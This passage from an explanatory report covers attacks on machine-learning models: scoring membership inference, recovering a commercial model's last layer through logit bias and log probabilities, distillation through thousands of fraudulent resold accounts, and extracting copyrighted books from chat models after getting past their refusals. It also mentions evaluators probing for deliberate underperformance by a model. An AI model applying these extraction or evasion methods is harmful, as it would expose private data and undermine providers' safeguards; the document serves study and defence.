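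These percentages depend on the test having used equal numbers of members and non-members. In such a test, an attack that finds every member and is right in 94 per cent of its positive verdicts wrongly flags about 6 per cent of non-members. If only one person in a hundred were a member, the same attack would wrongly flag about six people for every member it found, and only about 14 per cent of its positive verdicts would be right.

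### Scoring membership inference

Most researchers in the following years reported average accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on a test in which half the records came from the training data. This measure can mislead. In an invented example, a clinic trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients, and an attacker has those records mixed with the records of 1,000 other people. The model's predictions have low confidence for 250 of the others, but its scores for the remaining 750 fall in the same range as those for the patients. The attacker labels the 250 as outsiders and everyone else as patients. This gives an accuracy of 62.5%, although the attacker can't tell which of the 1,750 people labelled as patients really are patients.

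This test correctly labels all 1,000 patients and 250 of the outsiders. It is good at ruling people out, but it can't reliably identify any patient, even though its accuracy of 62.5 per cent suggests a leak. Only 57 per cent of the people it labels as patients are patients, and their scores are too similar for the attacker to pick out a group with better odds.

Suppose another test correctly identifies ten patients and labels everyone else an outsider. Its accuracy is 50.5 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin, but it has revealed ten people's private information.

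In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report an attack's true positive rate when its false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. This score separates the two cases in the invented example, where a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent allows one false alarm. The first test would then find about one patient in a thousand, no better than chance, while the second would find ten.

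They found the same pattern in real attacks. One simple method labels a record as a member of the training set if the model's error on it is small. Against a model that classified small photographs, the method was about 60 per cent accurate overall. But of the one per cent of pictures it rated most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members, while none of those it rated least likely were.

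The table gives results for two standard sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories. "Found" is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 found | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag records with small errors | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
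| A 2018-era method that judges only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Carlini and colleagues' method | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The method that judges only unusual records has the worst accuracy in the table but finds more members than the two methods above it. The newest method improves on the others mainly by allowing for how hard each record is. High confidence about a plain picture of a lorry is weak evidence that the model trained on it, because the model may be confident either way. The same confidence about a strange picture is much stronger evidence.

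The older method's low scores don't overturn the 2017 findings, because Carlini and colleagues attacked more accurate models. These classified about 92 per cent of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the overfitted model in the earlier study. Their own attack also required a lot of preparation, including training up to 256 models on similar data. On a small language model, it found 1.4 per cent of the members of the training set. Results for large language models came later, in research on training data extraction.

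The new score also relates directly to differential privacy. If a training procedure is ε-differentially private, the true positive rate of any membership test is at most exp(ε) times its false positive rate. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can find at most about 0.27 per cent of members. With ε = 5, the limit is nearly 15 per cent. Average accuracy does not translate as directly into a limit on the risk to the most exposed people.

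### Part of a commercial language model

The extraction methods of 2016 did not scale to large language models, and for years nobody had recovered exact parameters from one in commercial use. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer. They attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, through the same API that customers use.

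That API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Its "logit bias" setting also let customers raise or lower the model's scores for chosen tokens. Together, these features revealed the model's scores for far more than five tokens.

The scores expose the last layer because they are computed from a much shorter list of numbers. Just before it chooses a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into *h* numbers, where *h* is called the model's width. The last layer turns these into one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. In the smallest LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000. Because all 32,000 scores derive from 4,096 numbers, they cannot vary freely, and someone who analyses how they vary together can work out the width and, up to a limit, the layer itself.

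| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, using fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage. They stopped at an estimate for the other three because they wanted to protect the weights.

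They recovered at most one layer of any model, not a working copy. In the smallest LLaMA, a layer of this kind holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2 per cent. The recovered layer was also scrambled, because many versions of it would produce identical outputs and no number of queries can distinguish them. The researchers had no obvious way to reach the layers beneath and expected no immediate practical consequences. The result matters mainly because an ordinary customer could find out a model's width, which the companies had kept secret, for between $1 and $800, depending on the model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described the field as having managed to steal only isolated components.

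### What providers restricted, and who pays for it

The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper proposed. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt in the output. Together, these had returned probabilities for the prompt's own tokens.

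One proposal was to refuse any request that uses both logit bias and log probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because the researchers could also recover the hidden scores with logit bias alone. Removing logit bias would stop their methods, but customers use it to keep outputs to a fixed format or to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. A list of forbidden tokens could replace some of these uses.

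A rate limit on total queries would have to be very low to matter, because an attacker can extract a whole layer for $12. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias requests for any one prompt. The provider would then have to store every user's prompts and count them across accounts, since one attacker can open many, and that pooled record would create a privacy risk. Adding enough noise to the scores would also work, but would make them less useful to everyone.

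How precise a provider can safely make a model's scores depends on what it wants to protect. Rounding the face model's scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped Fredrikson and colleagues from producing a recognisable face, though they hadn't tried to adapt their attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to two or three decimal places weakened attacks that copy classifiers, but these attacks remained far more efficient than copying from labels alone. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes an attack by Song and Shmatikov that used no scores and very few queries to detect whether a model had trained on a particular user's texts.

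Withholding scores would harm honest customers. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting in the Dark*, used the probabilities from a commercial image-recognition API to improve its accuracy on unfamiliar images by 5.2 percentage points, at a cost of 40 cents. Their method cannot work from labels alone. Withholding scores would also harm outside evaluators who rely on token probabilities.

Withholding the probabilities from users of an ordinary chat product does little harm, because few of them want the numbers. The case for removing them from a developer's API is weaker. The 2024 attack needed more than the display of a few probabilities, which by themselves may reveal only minor technical details. For example, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that twenty log probabilities from one API call reveal the number format in which a model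 computes its scores. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a more compact format than OpenAI's older models.

Restrictions on probabilities also do not affect the text of the answers. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on those answers.

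## Deciding who may use a language model, 2019 to 2026

Companies that built large language models had to decide who could query them and who could have the weights, as well as whether to limit what customers learned from each answer by withholding token probabilities. AI researchers had usually published a finished model along with its paper, but in February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English prose, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk.

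OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending in November 2019 with the full model of 1.5 billion. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, says that the intervals gave researchers time to examine each version and made OpenAI more confident that releasing the models was safe.

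This staged release let OpenAI control only the timing. Anyone could download a version once it was out, and OpenAI could not have recalled it, though it could have cancelled the remaining releases. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let customers query the model through an API, so it could watch for misuse, change the model and close accounts.

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach structured access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, quote his definition, which describes "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. An API is effective at preventing modification, because customers never hold the weights and can change them only through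 whatever fine-tuning the provider sells. It is less effective at preventing reproduction, because customers keep the answers and can train another model on them.

### What researchers could no longer do

Keeping the weights private also shut out people who wanted to study the models. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access their work required. They sorted this access into five kinds: sampling (sending inputs and reading outputs), fine-tuning, inspecting the model's internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data or earlier versions of the model.

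Limits on access least affected people who measured what models could do. Most of their tests involved only behaviour, so an ordinary API was often enough, preferably with some fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, needed to read and alter its weights and activations. Some researchers had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the most capable models, whose internals they could not access. Others could run their experiments but not explain the results, because they did not know how the company had trained the model.

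Bucknall and Trager proposed that providers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. These would show the model's scores for each token, allow fine-tuning, and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. They would also keep old versions available, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a retired model. The aim was to give researchers only the access their work required, which assumes that the provider can judge both the researcher and the project.

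### Seven levels of release

Brammer's study, published two months later, covers the public as well as researchers. It divides release into seven levels, drawing on work by Irene Solaiman, Shevlane and others.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the provider can monitor | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | All use, since it is internal | Everything |
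| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Nothing about how readers use it | Nothing that people have already read |
| 2. Query API | Outputs | Inputs and outputs, with filters and rate limits | Access to the model |
| 3. Modular API | Outputs and some components or training details | Logs of each user's interactions | Access, but not what a user has learned |
| 4. Gated download | A copy, after applying or registering | Who applied, but not what they do with it | Permission to use it, but not the copy |
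| 5. Non-gated download | A copy of some components | The number of downloads | Nothing, in practice |
| 6. Fully open | A copy of every component | Almost nothing | Nothing |

Providers lose the most control between levels 3 and 4, because filters, logs and rate limits run on their servers and no longer apply once a model is downloaded and run elsewhere. Requiring people to apply for access does not restore this control. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and one week after it began taking requests, somebody leaked the weights online. Brammer therefore considers the risks of gated and non-gated downloads only marginally different.

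A licence can still impose conditions at these levels. Meta's terms for LLaMA 2, for example, forbade using it to train other models, but Meta could not monitor the computers on which a breach would take place.

Brammer concluded that as access increases, so do the risks of malicious use and of developers and users ignoring safeguards and rules. The risk of reinforcing social bias varies across the levels without a clear trend. These are the judgements of a working group, informed by interviews and a survey, and by the study's own account some of them go beyond existing data. The ratings cover only risks, so they cannot settle whether a given level of release is worthwhile.

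### The case for open weights

The surveyors could run an open-weight model on their own server, so client contracts would stay on their premises. No provider could retire the version they had tested or close their account. But they would have to supply their own filters and monitoring.

Open models also let many people look for faults. Brammer traces this argument to the long debate over open-source software, and cites a White House advisory committee that saw potential security advantages in the open approach in 2000. The comparison is imperfect. When someone finds a flaw in open software, its maintainers publish a fix and most users install it. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

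The argument from research is stronger. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour on open models, and that no external evaluators have tried them on a closed one. Much of what outsiders know about white-box testing therefore comes from models that anybody can download. If every company had followed OpenAI's example with GPT-3, there would be much less evidence for giving evaluators deeper access to closed models.

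### Sixteen million exchanges

The case for offering a model through an API rather than as a download depends on the provider knowing who its customers are and being able to refuse some of them. Distillation tested whether providers could do this. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers generated by a strong "teacher" model. The student does not acquire the teacher's parameters and cannot learn all of its abilities, but it can learn selected skills for much less than they cost to develop.

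Training one model on another's answers may not take many of them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A provider that set its query limits low enough to prevent this would lose many of its business customers.

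Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
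| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

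DeepSeek accounted for under one per cent of the exchanges, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. In some requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to train another model. In others, it had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Providers withhold a model's own chain of thought partly to keep it from competitors, and these requests were a way to get a substitute from the ordinary output.

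Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy office worker could reach in a few months. Many of the requests also looked harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. It noticed, for instance, that some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had synchronized activity. A provider that judged each account separately would have had little reason to close any of them.

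Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another, so the closures raised the price of access but did not end it.

Anthropic responded with software that looks for signs of coordination between accounts and of distillation, including attempts to obtain written-out reasoning. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters used most. It was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material without making them worse for customers, but did not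 report how well these worked.

The evidence for the campaigns is fairly good, though it comes from Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and supports the US export controls on advanced chips that it accuses them of undermining. Anthropic attributed each campaign on several grounds, including network addresses and request records, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors. Google has reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, according to Just Security. Counting the exchanges does not establish how much the answers improved the three developers' models.

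### The American advisory and the Chinese replies

ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes an April White House memo in which the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that campaigns based in China used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and limiting distillation.

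On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers that Anthropic had named. It accused the six of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. It also said that they had bought access through cloud companies and resellers, and had saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

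The advisory is not careful enough about dates for an accusation of this kind. It alleges that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic did not release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025. The advisory itself says R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the period they give would still be wrong. The error does not affect Anthropic's separate evidence about DeepSeek's accounts.

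The agencies recommended three measures to American AI companies. Two of them, watching for suspicious patterns of use and sharing information with other companies, resemble what Anthropic was already doing. The third was to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they would gain less from training on them. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling may never find out that its answers are slightly worse, whereas it could complain if its account were closed. For example, if the surveyors' IT team sent thousands of similar questions to test their assistant, they might look rather like a distiller, and they would be relying on the answers.

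China's Ministry of Commerce had already replied to similar accusations in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry dismissed the charges as lacking evidence or legal basis. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

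The day after the advisory, the ministry repeated its argument that distillation is a neutral and common technique that American companies also use. In the same statement, it said China would take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

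The two sides largely agree about the technique itself. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is not illegal. The American complaint is about access, specifically the false accounts, the evasion of regional limits and the breach of terms that restrict using a model's outputs to build a competitor. The Chinese statements defend the technique at length but contain little about the accounts. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese regulators said in private talks in July that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

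Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The same official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a comparison that could settle the question, such as how well the same model performs when trained with and without answers from American models.

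### Resold access and identity checks

Resold access also goes to people who are not competitors. The reseller with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts served unrelated customers as well as the Chinese developers, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI describe a grey market. Its dealers, known as "transfer stations", help buyers get round regional limits and safeguards, and make it harder for providers to trace the buyers.

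Computer security is a hard case for any provider because a request to find the weak point in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or an attacker. Refusing both leaves the maintainer worse defended, and answering both helps the attacker. The provider can avoid this choice only by finding out who is asking, which is the reason to give verified users answers that the general public does not get.

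Resale especially weakens this arrangement. A check at sign-up establishes who opened an account but not who uses it later, and an account with extra privileges is worth more to a reseller than an ordinary one. Anthropic tightened its checks for three programmes, including one for security researchers and one for students and teachers, groups that a provider has good reason to favour. Stricter checks also put off some of these people. For example, a student who looks for software flaws as a hobby may have no employer to vouch for her.

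### What is left once the weights are public

Identity checks can't restrict who uses a model that anybody can download. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer refuse a request or close an account. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. The developer's remaining option is to control what the model learns in the first place.

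A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if someone trains away its refusals. The filtering is unlikely to be perfect. Charnock and colleagues' list of facts that a company could give evaluators includes the topics and sources it excluded and its estimate of how much material with both harmless and harmful uses got past its filters.

Leaving material out of the training data should work best where the dangerous knowledge is separate from what ordinary users need. Computer security is a hard case here too, because a model can hardly learn to repair software without learning how software fails.

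Leaving material out of a model's training data is also a weaker barrier than closing a user's account. Someone with the weights, the omitted material and enough computing power could try to train the model on it, and the developer would not know.

### Three levels for evaluators

Unlike a reseller's customers, outside evaluators are known to the provider by name. The provider signs contracts with them and can watch what they do, yet it often gives them little more access than the public gets. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, with each level including everything in the one before.

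| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | What testers can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including versions without safety training or filters, and the chain of thought | System prompt, topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards | Obvious weaknesses, and dangerous abilities that refusals would hide |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's own data, responses of the safety filters | The company's own test methods, and settings used in the product | Hidden behaviours that fine-tuning brings out, and more precise estimates of ability |
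| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters, fine-tuning towards an objective the tester sets | Full internal test reports, details of the training data | Abilities and behaviours that questioning misses, including deliberate underperformance |

In the researchers' reading, the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. AL1 would suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on its test results.

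Even AL1 provides more than some evaluators have received, because it includes the code's 20 business days of testing and some have had only a week. In a week, testers can run existing tests and try obvious prompts, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access, such as to token probabilities, can make up for some of the lost time.

Information matters because test results are easy to misread without it. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt may forbid the answer. A tester who can read the system prompt is more likely to be able to tell which. At the lowest level, a company only has to make brief statements about its own findings. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's results did not contradict OpenAI's own. A tester at AL3 could check such a statement by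 reading the company's internal reports.

Companies have already given evaluators parts of AL2. OpenAI has previously provided fine-tuning and token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have let British and American government testers examine several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the leading companies could provide AL2 now, but describe AL3 as experimental.

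The main objection to deeper access is the security risk, which depends on what the evaluator receives. A version of the model without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Notes on how to get past the filters would help an attacker if they leaked. Token probabilities can reveal a model's width, as they did with OpenAI's models in 2024, and gradients and activations might reveal more, perhaps even weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

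Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries let auditors see sensitive material under similar conditions. A company can issue accounts that expire, limit each evaluator to what the task requires, record every file opened, and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its premises. These measures are easier to enforce on a dozen named testers than on 24,000 anonymous accounts. They also take up staff time while the company is preparing a release, and the staff may never have run such measures before.

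For AL3, the researchers put some of their hope in technical tools that would let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights. One candidate is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read. These still require all parties to be online at the same time, and the tools in general will probably have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for computations as large as a leading model's.

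## Recovering training data from language models, 2021 to 2026

Developers who distil a language model mostly collect new text, but some of a model's output repeats passages from its training data, which may include documents the provider never meant to publish.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) says a model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability, which indicates that its weights hold information about those words. Extraction is narrower, and means that somebody prompts the model and gets the memorised passage back. People often confuse extraction with three other outcomes. In the examples below, the surveyors have had a model fine-tuned on their old reports.

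| Outcome | What somebody learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data extraction | The words of a training document | The model prints two paragraphs from the survey of a house |
| Membership inference | Whether a document they already hold was in the training data | A homeowner finds out that the firm used the report on her house |
| Property inference | A fact about the dataset as a whole | A competitor learns that a third of the firm's work involves subsidence |
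| Attribute inference | A fact about the person who wrote a text | The model guesses a client's age and home town from his emails |

Attribute inference reveals nothing about the training data, because the model works from what the person has written in the prompt.

### Why models repeat what they trained on

A model gets better at predicting the next token mostly by learning grammar and common facts. When a licence notice or poem appears hundreds of times in the training data, the model can reduce its errors further by memorising the exact wording.

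Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Larger models also memorise more, presumably because they have more parameters in which to store rare text.

A match between a model's output and a book doesn't always come from memory, since a good model can also guess a likely phrase. The probability that a model continues a prompt *p* with a particular sequence of tokens *y*₁ … *y*ₗ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

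*q*(*y* | *p*) = ∏ₜ *q*(*y*ₜ | *p*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

If a model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it will produce a given run of ten tokens about once in a thousand tries, and a given run of fifty about once in 10¹⁵. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99 per cent, it will produce all fifty 61 per cent of the time. A long match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unlike a short one. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

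A better test compares training text with similar text that the model never trained on. Cooper and colleagues ran this test with Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The model correctly continued 7.54 per cent of training passages for ten tokens, and up to 1.84 per cent of passages written too late to be in its training data, so up to about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing.

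The same comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a 50-token passage needed a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ to stand out from comparable text outside the training data. No one could run enough queries to see such a passage appear, so failing to extract a text is poor evidence that it is absent from the weights.

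### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave the first large demonstration of training data recovery in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They attacked GPT-2 using only its outputs and token probabilities, which is grey-box access by the usual audit definition. Of 1,800 generated passages that they suspected were memorised, 604 were. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and a few had each appeared in only one training document.

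Companies then trained their models to hold conversations. Chat models seldom reproduced training text when researchers used the older methods, but this protection was weak. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200, using the same black-box access as any customer. The longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. Because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, the researchers counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of web text.

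### Books from commercial models

Memorisation soon became a legal issue as well. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. In 2025 two American judges found that training on books could be fair use, and both noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs.

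In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for such copying in four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had black-box access, without token probabilities, and gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book. They tried eleven books under copyright and two in the public domain. A passage counted as extracted only if it matched at least 100 words of the book, in order and nearly verbatim. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

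| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main run | Had to get past refusals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

These are the best runs for an exceptionally well-known book. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, although Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and failed.

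The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text from it when they started again at later chapters. A small percentage can also be a lot of text. The 4 per cent recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product by late November, but companies routinely retire old models, so the removal may have been unrelated. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

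### A disputed figure of 85 to 90 per cent

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They reported that the models then reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book in tests on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make models reproduce text by more than 30 other writers.

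That percentage is the share of a book's words that fall within matches of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, considers the measure invalid. Five words is far below the usual minimum. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages being tested, so a capable model could have rebuilt short phrases from the names and events it was given. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent but no matching passage longer than 20 words. Cooper also estimated that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, and the output was scattered fragments that a reader would need the original book to put in order.

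One version of the study breaks down the matches by length, and the results support much of this criticism. In the tests on other writers' books, matches covered 48.5 per cent of the text on average, but 77 per cent of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6 per cent were in matches of more than 50 words, or roughly 3 per cent of the text. That version also estimates chance coverage at 11 per cent, by comparing each book with text generated for an unrelated one. But the prompts for that text summarised the unrelated book, so this check can't show how much the summaries gave away.

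Some of the long matches are beyond dispute. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words, whereas its longest match before fine-tuning was 26 words. The longest passage in the study exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning can clearly make a chat model reproduce memorised text that it doesn't normally output, but the study doesn't show that a user can get most of a typical book this way.

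### Was a text in the training data?

Membership inference has worked much less well than extraction on language models. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her essay can't rely on the model to reproduce it, so she needs a test that works on text the model hasn't stored word for word. Researchers usually score such tests by AUC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect test scores 1.

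Several groups found that attacks meant to tell whether a text was in a large model's training data barely beat guessing. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to larger models learning from larger datasets in fewer passes, so that each text affects the model less. Other groups reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they had compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended. An attack could do well on that comparison by detecting changes in topic and vocabulary over time.

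The results may have been weak because the attacks were poor, as most skipped the compute-intensive step of training other models for comparison, or because large models reveal little about their training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them for each attack.

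The stronger attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever the models were trained normally. The highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC on the largest model was 0.553. Repetition helped the attack here too, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it.

Both explanations were partly right. The attack also needed the models' error on each text, knowledge of how they had been trained, and a large stock of similar data, none of which an ordinary customer of a commercial model has. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and AUC, like average accuracy, can fail to show that an attack identifies a few records with confidence. The results give reason to doubt any claim to have proved by this method that a large model was trained on one particular page. Combining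 weak signals from many texts to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset is more promising.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts their membership attack identified and those that a model would reproduce. A model that resists membership tests may therefore still reproduce its training data. For an author trying to show that a model was trained on their book, a long extracted passage is also better evidence than a membership score, because a model is very unlikely to produce hundreds of the book's words in order without having trained on them.

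### Facts about a whole dataset

A company may want to hide overall statistics about its records even if no single record is secret. A hospital, for example, might not want people to know how many of its patients have HIV. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested whether a fine-tuned model reveals such figures. They fine-tuned three open models on conversations between patients and doctors in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were women, then tried to recover that percentage.

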